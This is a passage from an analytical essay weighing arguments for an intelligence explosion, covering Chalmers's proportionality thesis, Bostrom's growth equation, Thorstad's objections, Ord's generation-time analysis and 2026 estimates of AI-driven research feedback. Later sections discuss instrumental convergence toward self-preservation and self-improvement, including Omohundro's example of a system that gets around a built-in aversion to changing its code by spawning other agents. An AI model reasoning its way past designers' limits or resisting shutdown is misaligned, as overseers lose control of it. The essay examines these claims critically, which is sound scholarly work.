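- Among the systems that descend from us, whenever a has more G than b, G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

For example, let G be programming ability, one of Chalmers's suggestions. Suppose our score is 100 and the best system we can build scores 110. That system has 1.1 times our ability, so it can build one that scores at least 1.1 times 110, or 121. The next scores at least 133, and so on. The second condition is the proportionality thesis applied to a specific capacity.

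H doesn't have to grow in proportion to G. Chalmers requires only that for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system has at least that much H. If a hundredfold increase in H took a thousandfold increase in G, and each generation had 10% more G than the last, it would take 73 generations. The relation also needs to hold for only one type of system, as long as systems of that type can create others of the same type.

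This version deals well with the objection that there is no single property called intelligence. It also gives Chalmers a partial answer to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who, in Awret's summary, argues that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity. A defender who chooses design capacity as G no longer has to show that intelligence improves it, but must still show that better designers can create still better ones, and that their other abilities also improve.

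Whether the second condition holds still depends on the scale. Suppose every system can create one with twice its own programming score. A system that scores 200 can create one that scores 400, and a system that scores 100 can create one that scores 200, so the condition holds. On a logarithmic scale, the two systems score 2.30 and 2, and their best creations score 2.60 and 2.30. The stronger system now has 15% more G than the weaker one, but its creation has only 13% more than the weaker system's, so the condition fails. Programming has natural units, such as the number of working programs a system writes in a week, but that number also depends on speed, which Chalmers treats as separate from intelligence.

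### What improves along with programming

Programming ability is a natural choice for G because AI systems are software. But as in the delivery robot example, programmers write the training program, not the weights. The quality of a trained system also depends on its data, its rewards and the available computing power. Someone has to decide which ideas are worth an expensive training run and whether an apparent improvement is real.

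Research judgement of this kind is an obvious candidate for H, since science depends on it, but it may also be necessary for G. If programming ability improves but judgement doesn't, better programmers may be unable to build even better ones. Chalmers allows for such cases by letting high levels of G and H together lead to higher levels of each, but a defender of the argument then has to show that both would rise.

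Recent experiments with language models test how far gains in one area carry over to others. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examines the common claim that training on code improves reasoning in general, using controlled pretraining experiments on 10 trillion tokens sorted finely by subject. When the researchers counted only complete, executable programs as code and controlled for text that mixes code with ordinary language, more code made the models much better at programming but not at reasoning in general. More code also worsened performance on tasks that need a lot of knowledge, and especially on complex mathematics.

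According to the paper, worked reasoning in material that mixes text with code or mathematics produces the reasoning gains that people usually credit to code. When the researchers put more structured examples into a fixed amount of mathematical material, the models improved considerably on difficult mathematics and largely kept their programming ability.

This is evidence against assuming that a model that gets better at programming also gets better at other things. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because it concerns what models learn from reading code. A model that learned to program better in another way, such as by writing programs and testing them, might improve more in other areas.

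Whether a model's gains in mathematics carry over to other areas seems to depend on how it was trained. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examines whether models that improve at mathematics also improve at science questions, coding, planning and logic, and at tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. The gains carried over in only some models. The researchers then trained models on mathematics alone. Those trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other areas, unlike those trained to imitate worked examples. The same difference appeared across models of different sizes and designs.

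A defender of Chalmers can use this result, because Chalmers needs only one type of system in which G and H correlate, and models trained by reinforcement learning might be that type. The result also makes the correlation look more like a product of particular training methods than a fact about intelligence.

*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) reports less carry-over from mathematics. Its method trains a model on its own answers without any reward. After training on mathematics, a Qwen model's average score on five general benchmarks went from 34.9 to 35.0. In another experiment, researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on questions about science, logic and everyday reasoning. Its score on questions that require combining facts from several documents rose from 11.67 to 14.44 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 1.55 to 4.09 points). So the method can produce gains on new tasks,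 at least when those tasks also involve reasoning in words.

Chalmers requires only that enough G eventually brings more H, so H could stay level for a long time and then rise. The flat average after mathematical training therefore does not refute him. But the claim is hard to test, because almost any result from today's models is compatible with it. A claim that H will rise within a particular number of generations is more useful, because such experiments could count against it.

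None of these experiments measured research judgement. Their benchmarks mostly use questions that someone else chose and that have known answers, whereas a researcher has to find a question worth asking and often can't look up the answer. Gains in mathematics that carry over to science questions are encouraging for a defender, but *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against inferring broad abilities from success on one type of task.

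Chalmers can also reply that a system need not have H itself, as long as it can create other systems that do. He uses happiness as an example: a better designer may not be happier, but it might be better at creating happy systems. Programmers have already done something similar with chess, by building programs that play far better than they do.

Chess is an easy case, however, because a program can play millions of games against itself and count its wins. Training a system to have good research judgement would require a comparable score, but the value of a research idea may not be clear for years. Training on a quicker substitute, such as whether reviewers like the idea, could produce a system that is good at pleasing reviewers, much as the CoinRun agent learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

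## The premise that improvement will keep accelerating

Even if research judgement improved along with programming, an intelligence explosion would depend on how much each generation of machines improves on the last. Under Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that gain does not shrink. At a steady 10% per generation, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations, and even slight shrinkage in the gain makes a big difference over that many.

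| Gain in each generation | Level after 49 generations | Highest level it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 107 times the start | No limit |
| 10%, with each gain 2% smaller than the last (9.8%, 9.6%, ...) | 21 times | About 130 times |
| 10%, with each gain 3% smaller than the last (9.7%, 9.4%, ...) | 12 times | About 26 times |
| 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, ...) | 1.6 times | No limit |
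| 10%, halving each time (10%, 5%, 2.5%, ...) | 1.2 times | 1.21 times |

If the second gain is 9.7% instead of 10%, and later gains keep shrinking by the same proportion, improvement levels off at about 25 times the starting level, a quarter of the hundredfold rise. If each gain is 10% divided by the generation number, growth never stops, but a hundredfold rise takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. The thesis therefore has to hold almost exactly for dozens of generations.

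### Turing as evidence

Chalmers defends the thesis briefly. He thinks a 10% rise in intelligence would, if anything, bring breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10%. For example, he suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and an average human made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

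In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single data point from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held then and still deny that it would hold after many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed what he did.

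Chalmers can partly answer the charge of confusion by basing his argument on design ability instead of general intelligence. But then the machines Turing designed would have to be good designers themselves, and Thorstad doubts they could design anything at all. He also sees no reason to think the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person is small. The example gives the thesis very little support.

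### Bostrom's equation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question of speed into an equation:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into a system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Suppose a machine does all its own design work, its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, and it starts by improving at 10% a month. How its intelligence grows after that depends entirely on recalcitrance.

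| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Kind of growth | Level after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | Linear | 1.9 times the start |
| Stays the same | Exponential | 2.5 times |
| Falls as 1/I | Hyperbolic | 10 times, and infinite at 10 months |

Hyperbolic growth means that the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Bostrom got it by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. He supposed that people's effort alone would double the system's capacity every 18 months, and that the system would then start to contribute as well. His published figures fit a version in which people and the system contribute equally at the start:

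dI/dt = k(1 + I)I, with k = (log 2)/18

Here t is in months and I starts at 1. The 1 in the bracket stands for the people's effort, and the I in the bracket stands for the system's own effort. The I outside the bracket comes from the falling recalcitrance. Intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, reaches 10 times its starting level after 15.5 months and 100 times after 17.7, and becomes infinite at 18.

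Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If constant effort produces regular doublings, each unit of capacity must be getting easier to add. Thorstad replies that the effort grew. In 2014 the semiconductor industry needed about 18 times as much research to sustain the doublings as it did in 1971.

That correction weakens the argument less than it seems to. Capacity that doubles every two years grows about 3-million-fold in 43 years, so if effort grew 18-fold, the effort per added transistor still fell by a factor of about 165,000. In that case, recalcitrance fell roughly as 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I, and Bostrom's equation still reaches infinity at a finite date.

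Thorstad's other correction is much more serious. Transistor counts rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If each doubling of transistors instead adds the same amount of intelligence, then intelligence rose at a steady rate while the effort rose 18-fold. Recalcitrance therefore went up, and the equation gives no explosion.

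Bostrom also gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low for a while. For example, after the first simulation of a human brain, engineers could quickly simplify it, and a system that had read little could read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these scenarios plausible, but sees no reason to expect such gains to continue once engineers have made the obvious improvements. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, which Thorstad thinks only restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

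### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad does not claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. He argues that its defenders have not met the burden of proof, for these reasons:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. A model from 1960 had world population reaching infinity in 2026, but projections now have it flattening out at about 11 billion by 2100.
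2. Good ideas become harder to find, much as fish do in a pond that nobody restocks. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
3. A single bottleneck can slow everything down. If engineers could make nine-tenths of an algorithm's work instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the whole algorithm would run only ten times faster.
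4. Physical limits intervene. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements.

Stronger claims need more evidence. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly bring safety-relevant changes within a short time.

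Anyone who replies this way gives up the claim Thorstad attacks, that growth accelerates until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He can fairly point out that the weaker claim supports weaker conclusions. A slower rise, for instance, would give people more time to react and make it harder for one system to dominate the others. But a company deciding how to supervise its research would have to plan for a short burst of very rapid progress even if Thorstad is right about the long run.

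Few defenders of an explosion would deny that physical limits exist. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. A hyperbolic curve can still describe part of the process well, just as an exponential curve describes the early growth of a population that later runs out of food. The important question is how far above human ability the limits lie. Ord lists several that could apply well before any ultimate limit on intelligence, including the best performance possible on silicon chips and a lack of training data in some subjects.

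Thorstad's comparison of hardware and performance depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo points, and Ord points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo points but exponentially in its odds of winning.

Thorstad invites defenders to name a measure that shows exponential improvement, and the odds of winning at chess seem to qualify. Another candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, which has grown at least exponentially in recent years. These measures weaken Thorstad's evidence against the proportionality thesis, but they don't support the thesis itself, because neither shows that a better system is proportionately better at designing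 its successor.

### More researchers for harder ideas

A more substantial answer to the point about scarcer ideas comes from the economics of growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that growth can be hyperbolic even if research has strongly diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most of the work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Each idea takes more research than the last, but there are also more researchers.

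A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 makes the condition precise. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms and L the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, so the equation already accounts for the effect Thorstad illustrates with a fish pond.

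Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. With a fixed number of human researchers, the rate of progress is proportional to A^0.5, so growth is slower than exponential. If AI systems do the research on a fixed supply of chips, doubling the efficiency of their algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so L is proportional to A. The exponent on A becomes 1 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, which gives hyperbolic growth. If β were 1 instead, the exponent would be 0.8 and growth would still be slower than exponential. In this model, an explosion happens only if λ is greater than β.

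Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders build diminishing returns into their models, and he is right that better researchers do not make the remaining ideas easier to find. His drug and semiconductor figures show that β is above zero, but not that it exceeds λ. Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated these quantities in 2024 and found that returns to software research might be high enough for an explosion, although their evidence was mixed and varied between fields.

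The model also leaves a gap in the defenders' argument. Ord observes that it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which is not the same as an explosion in intelligence. A million copies of a mediocre researcher might never have an idea that requires a better researcher.

A discussion below the announcement of *Rebooting the singularity* considers how useful copies of a worker would be. The post's author imagines duplicating Ava, a talented engineer at a leading AI company. Copies of Ava would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones, while a company that kept hiring different people would eventually have to accept weaker candidates. A critic replies that a few copies might help in proportion to their number, but a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. That would mean a lower λ in the equation, though nobody has yet measured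 the effect in a research department of identical workers.

### How long each generation takes

In Bostrom's equation, improvement is continuous, so a slightly better system immediately works slightly better on the next improvement. But AI systems improve in steps, because a company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that recent models of explosive growth have neglected it.

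To see its effect, take Bostrom's equation but let the improvements count only at the end of each month.

| Time | Continuous improvement | Monthly steps |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 to 8 months | 2 times the start | 2 times |
| 18 months | Infinite | 12 times |
| 24 months | Undefined | Nearly 500,000 times |

A process with only 18 finite steps cannot reach infinity, however large the steps are. To reach infinity by some date, it would have to complete infinitely many generations before then, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough that all the generations together take a finite time.

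Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers design the chips they run on, and each generation of chips doubles the researchers' speed. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, and the one after that 6 months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., never exceeds 4 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. If the times were instead 2 years divided by the generation number (2, 1, ⅔, ½, ...), they would also shrink towards zero, but their total would grow without limit, so the speed would not become infinite by any date.

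Ord proves that total improvement becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to more than any limit. The improvements need not grow, since adding the same small amount each time is enough if the generations shorten fast enough to keep their total time finite. Without that finite total, there is no such date, even if the improvements grow astronomically.

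He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, and developing a better way to train a model takes months. A system can rewrite the code around a model within seconds, but these improvements probably run out quickly if the model stays the same.

If Solomonoff's doublings could never take less than 3 months, his researchers would be 32 times faster after 4 years instead of infinitely fast. From then on they would become 16 times faster every year. Ord expects a similar pattern, in which growth speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research, settles into a much faster exponential when the cycle cannot get any shorter, and finally levels off.

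Ord's argument removes the infinity from Bostrom's forecast but leaves most of the danger. In the version with monthly steps, the system is only 12 times its starting level when Bostrom's date passes, but six months later it is far beyond anything people could supervise. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

The argument also limits what we can learn from early measurements. Monthly gains of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be faster than exponential growth, but they would not show that growth was heading for infinity, because later generations could do better or worse than those measured so far. This counts against Chalmers's use of Turing and against treating a slowdown in one period as proof that no explosion can follow.

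### Whether researchers can replace computing power

In AI research, the most obvious bottleneck is the computing power that experiments need. AI researchers could be copied quickly because they are software, but if each of their ideas required a large experiment, most would spend their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how far research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power.

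Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the output. The table shows research effort when computing power stays at 1 and both inputs have equal weight.

| Research labour | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
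|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | About 250,000 | 2.00 |

With σ at 0.5, a million times as much labour only doubles the effort. An explosion driven by software alone would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as algorithms improve that a constant human staff could set it off. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires that λ exceed β, as in Jones's model.

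To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably substitutes. In their first version of the analysis, they found this pattern and estimated σ at 2.58.

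But the largest models also grew, and an experiment on a small model may not reveal what will work on a large one. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore measured research computing power by how many experiments it could run on models close in size to the largest. Each of these experiments became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper. This version gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

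Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions. The first version has better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer. The second version has a serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power and assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This assumption makes the number of possible large experiments constant, and that number is the focus of the second version.

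According to a more recent estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. That is a ratio of 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 3, although the categories may not match exactly. An error that stayed the same every year would not distort the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could distort them badly. The study has only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, so it does not settle whether limits on computing power would stop an explosion.

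Researchers could also work around a shortage of chips, for example by designing smaller experiments whose results carry over to large models. The shortage need not last, because companies can spend revenue from better AI systems on more chips. Expanding the chip supply is slower than improving software, because it requires new factories and power stations.

### Measuring the feedback loop in 2026

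The most direct way to test the premise is to measure how much today's AI systems speed up the making of their successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attempt this. (Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then do the same.) They ask whether progress could keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips. In their model, it could if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

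- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.
- The response of research effort to capability is the hardest to measure. It is the proportion by which research productivity rises when the index goes up by one point.

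The threshold for the last number is 15% per point, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6.

Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 7 points. To keep up the pace without more people or chips, those 7 points would have to triple the research effort too. Each point raises it by 9%, so 7 points do not quite double it. Progress is still fast because companies keep adding staff and chips, but the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the 9% figure has been rising lately, so they don't rule out it crossing the threshold soon.

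The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well. In one cited estimate, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the product would be 1.2 instead of 0.6. A correction in the other direction is just as possible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that went to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is below 1.

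Estimates of how much AI helps are also rough. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a figure of about 4. According to an essay by Favaro and Clark, the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Engineers can add more code without doing more research, and people can misjudge their own productivity, so the upward trend is more trustworthy than any of the figures.

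Even a product above 1 might speed up progress only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels run at 50% of the possible efficiency, AI systems can at most double it. AI systems are well suited to improving kernels because a program can time them automatically. If AI helped mainly with work of this kind, progress would speed up until the easy improvements were gone, then slow down again. The acceleration could also be narrow, making systems much better at optimizing algorithms but not at most other economically valuable work.

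AI researchers disagree about what will happen. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, though they may also be more inclined to believe in what they are building. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviews came before the 2026 figures, so they are better evidence of the arguments researchers make than of how many experts hold each view.

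According to published research, the main bottleneck in self-improvement is telling whether a change is an improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers, most of them from 2026. Nearly all described systems that improve against a standard set by someone else, usually with a person checking the results. Training a model on its own output works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but much less well elsewhere. Without outside feedback, language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

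This evidence is incomplete because the most advanced work takes place inside companies that publish only part of it. Anthropic has reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026. But Chen and colleagues note that, by Anthropic's own account, the systems are much better at carrying out research than at choosing which problems matter. Better automatic checking would help a system work on a problem it already has, but wouldn't help it choose one, and for now people mostly make that choice.

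## The premise that a machine would want to improve itself

An intelligence explosion that runs without people needs machines that choose to build better machines. The motivation premise is that a system that can improve itself, or build a better successor, would want to do so. Chalmers shows where this premise enters Good's argument by adding a condition. He writes that we should expect a sequence of ever more intelligent machines "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of".

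Requiring every machine to build its successor is a strong condition. If each machine in a single line has a 90% chance of doing so, the line has less than a 1% chance of lasting the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold rise at 10% per generation. With a 99% chance at each step, it has about a 61% chance. A larger population helps, because only one machine in each generation has to be willing. If each generation had ten machines that decided independently, each with an even chance of going ahead, the process would have about a 95% chance of lasting that long. But ten copies of one model might well all decide the same way.

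Chalmers assumes that anyone with a capacity will use it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. His motivational defeaters therefore include a lack of motivation and a motive not to act. Either could arise at any stage. People might lose interest in building human-level AI as it drew closer, or governments might prohibit it. When Chalmers discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not prevent human-level AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

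AI+ systems might also be unwilling to create successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they are intelligent enough to see that successors are not in their interests. A supporter of the argument could reply that a single AI+ that greatly values building better systems is enough. Chalmers thinks this may be right if that system comes first, but if others already exist, they may keep it under control. He finds it far from obvious that anything will stop the process, but that isn't a positive reason to believe the motivation premise.

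### Hill's challenge

In Communications of the ACM, Robin Hill asks people who take the singularity seriously to explain how a computer could come to actually want something, rather than just produce output that its programmers failed to anticipate. She thinks people who warn that AI might "go rogue" sometimes confuse the two, and that Bostrom assumes having a goal amounts to willing something.

She puts the question in terms of a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer. It has a tape of symbols, a set of internal states, and a table of transitions that determines what it does next, given its state and the symbol it is reading. According to the Church-Turing thesis, such a machine can carry out any computation that any computer can. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

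1. If a computer can want something, then whatever produces the want must have a place in a Turing machine.
2. Programmers can encode a goal in many ways, for example as the statement Wants(A, P), meaning that agent A wants P to be true. But then the programmer has supplied the goal. Hill is looking for V, the act of volition that yields a goal.
3. V can't be data on the tape, because that assumes what we are trying to explain.
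4. V can't be a state or a transition, because we would still have to ask what gave rise to it.
5. V can't be a random change to a symbol, because volition is deliberate.
6. V can't be an emergent property, because observers project such properties onto the machine from outside.
7. V can't be the running of the program, because a Turing machine only defines actions and doesn't perform them.

That leaves no place for V. Hill ends by asking what about wanting eludes computation, but she doesn't claim to have proved that computers can't want anything.

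One reply is that the same reasoning would rule out wants in brains. If a person's wish for coffee comes from a stored memory, something put that memory there. If it comes from a pattern of connections between brain cells, genes and experience produced that pattern. We never find an act of volition that nothing else explains, but people do want coffee. Hill could respond with step 7, since a brain performs its actions and a Turing machine doesn't, but a laptop performs its actions too. Step 7 distinguishes a description from a running machine, just as a circuit diagram of a heater differs from a heater, and neither a brain nor a laptop is just a description.

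To keep the argument, Hill would have to say what brains have that running computers lack. Chalmers mentions the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but points out that this would not rule out artificial systems that use the same processes. The comparison with brains shows only that Hill's search through the parts of a machine can't settle whether computers want things.

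A different reply starts from Hill's remark that goals are "of course, programmed in advance". That is true of the planning robot but not of the CoinRun agent. In her own terms, the tape at the start of that agent's training holds a training program, a game and a reward for reaching coins. Much later, it also holds weights that send the agent to the right-hand end of each level. This goal arose because the program strengthened whatever had led to reward, on levels where the coin was always at the end.

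Hill would probably answer that the engineers' will came first, because she thinks a program's apparent wants express a will that had to exist before them. But the engineers wanted an agent that went to the coin, so their will explains why there was an agent but not why it ran past the coin. Training explains that, and so gives an answer to her question "how did it get there?" for goals, though it does not show that the agent has wants in the sense she means.

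Wants in that sense may not matter to the explosion argument. Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour, and a machine that builds a better successor has the same effect on the world whether it wants to or merely acts as if it does. I think this is the best of the three replies, but someone still has to show that the behaviour would occur. A system can act as if it has a goal without acting as if it wants to improve itself, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room at 20 degrees. Hill's question about the origin of a want becomes a question about why a system would start improving itself, and defenders of an explosion need to answer it whatever they think about minds.

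### Why almost any goal might favour self-improvement

As in his lecture, Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that a system would want to improve itself because it would serve its goals better from then on. Because some changes would ruin a system, he expects it to study itself first if it doesn't understand itself well enough to find good ones. He calls these tendencies drives and claims they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

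In 2012 Bostrom set out two theses that make the argument more general. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the orthogonality thesis as the claim that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. A brilliant machine could care only about making paper clips, and it would use its intelligence to make more of them rather than conclude that they are pointless.

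Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Common examples are staying in operation, acquiring resources, keeping one's final goal and improving oneself. If the thesis is true, we can expect a sufficiently capable machine to improve itself even if we don't know its final goal. *Why We Need Friendly AI* makes this prediction about advanced AI systems. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says more simply that making yourself smarter will probably help you achieve whatever you want.

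LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions as exceptions a system whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible and one that aims to use as few resources as it can. Few engineers would choose such odd goals, and they do little to weaken a claim about most goals.

A more serious problem is that an agent would not necessarily pursue something just because it would help with a goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines this problem in the case of self-preservation. Even if staying in operation would raise an agent's chances of reaching some goal, it might not serve all the agent's final goals taken together. The same is true of self-improvement. An upgrade that makes the delivery robot faster may also put it out of service for a morning and delay Sam's coffee.

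*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that if a goal takes time to achieve, being shut down too early by definition lowers the chance of achieving it. Defenders of the premise that a machine would want to preserve itself can use this argument. No similar argument from definition exists for self-improvement, because a robot that can already deliver coffee can reach its goal without getting any better.

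*The Veto Variable* also reports Gallow's argument from decision theory that randomly picked desires would bias an agent towards particular choices but not guarantee them. A bias may be enough to worry about, but it is much weaker than a drive that every advanced system has. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of convergence fail to establish the claim that arguments about catastrophic risk need. However, according to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Gallow and Thorstad both find that convergence towards power lacks support, but don't claim to have shown that it is false.

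Chalmers suggests that designers might make systems disinclined to build successors, but Omohundro thinks trying to prevent self-improvement is hopeless. In the lecture transcript that Self-Aware Systems posted in 2009, he imagines a system that feels nauseous whenever it changes its source code. It might get around the nausea by building other agents to run the modified code, or by adding a new layer of software on top of its own and changing only that. He also cites the human self-improvement industry, which was then worth $8 billion.

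His example assumes a system that already has a strong reason to improve itself. He then puts an unpleasant feeling in its way, so it looks for a way around the feeling. A system without such a reason would not need to look for one. The money people spend on improving themselves shows that many humans want to improve, but humans have many motives that a machine may lack, such as wanting to impress other people.

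### What a system needs before it has a reason

Even on Omohundro's account, a goal gives a system reason to improve itself only under certain conditions:

- It has a stable final goal, so that there is something for the improvement to serve later on.
- It has foresight. It must know that it can change itself, and be able to estimate what the change would cost and bring.
- It is confident that its goal will survive the change. An improved system with a different goal might do nothing for the original one.

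To see how they interact, suppose the delivery robot's final goal is to make as many deliveries as possible before the office closes for good. It can upgrade itself, but upgrading takes as long as making 50 deliveries. There is also a risk that the upgrade changes its goal, in which case it makes no more deliveries. The last column gives the highest risk at which upgrading still produces at least as many deliveries on average as not upgrading.

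| Deliveries without the upgrade | Speed after upgrading | Deliveries if the goal survives | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.1 times | 275 | None, since the upgrade doesn't pay |
| 1,000 | 1.1 times | 1,045 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 2 times | 1,900 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 10 times | 9,500 | 89% |

The robot has the same goal in every row, but upgrading serves that goal only in some of them. With little time left, even a risk-free 10% improvement is a waste. For a tenfold improvement, the robot should accept a risk that most people would call reckless. If the goal were only to bring Sam one coffee, none of these upgrades would be worthwhile. Omohundro's argument therefore works best for open-ended goals and large improvements.

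The robot also needs these numbers, or at least estimates of them. The rule-following robot and the doorway learner don't even represent the option of upgrading. Omohundro's claim that systems without good self-models will try to create them doesn't help here, because a system must already have some foresight to recognize that a self-model would be useful.

The usual argument that a system would protect its final goal also assumes foresight. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the example of a machine that makes paper clips and considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The machine judges both options by its present goal, so it compares how many paper clips each would produce. Switching would normally produce fewer, so it keeps its present goal.

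This reasoning can also favour changing a goal. In an example from the same paper, a more powerful AI kidnaps the machine and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If refusing would end all paper clip production, giving in might result in more paper clips. *AGI Safety Literature Review* gives a more ordinary case, in which an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because other agents would then be more willing to make deals with it.

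Self-improvement and goal preservation are both on the list of convergent goals, but they can conflict. A system that retrains itself to improve risks changing its goal, so one that won't accept any such risk may have to stay as it is.

### Whether the final goal would stay fixed

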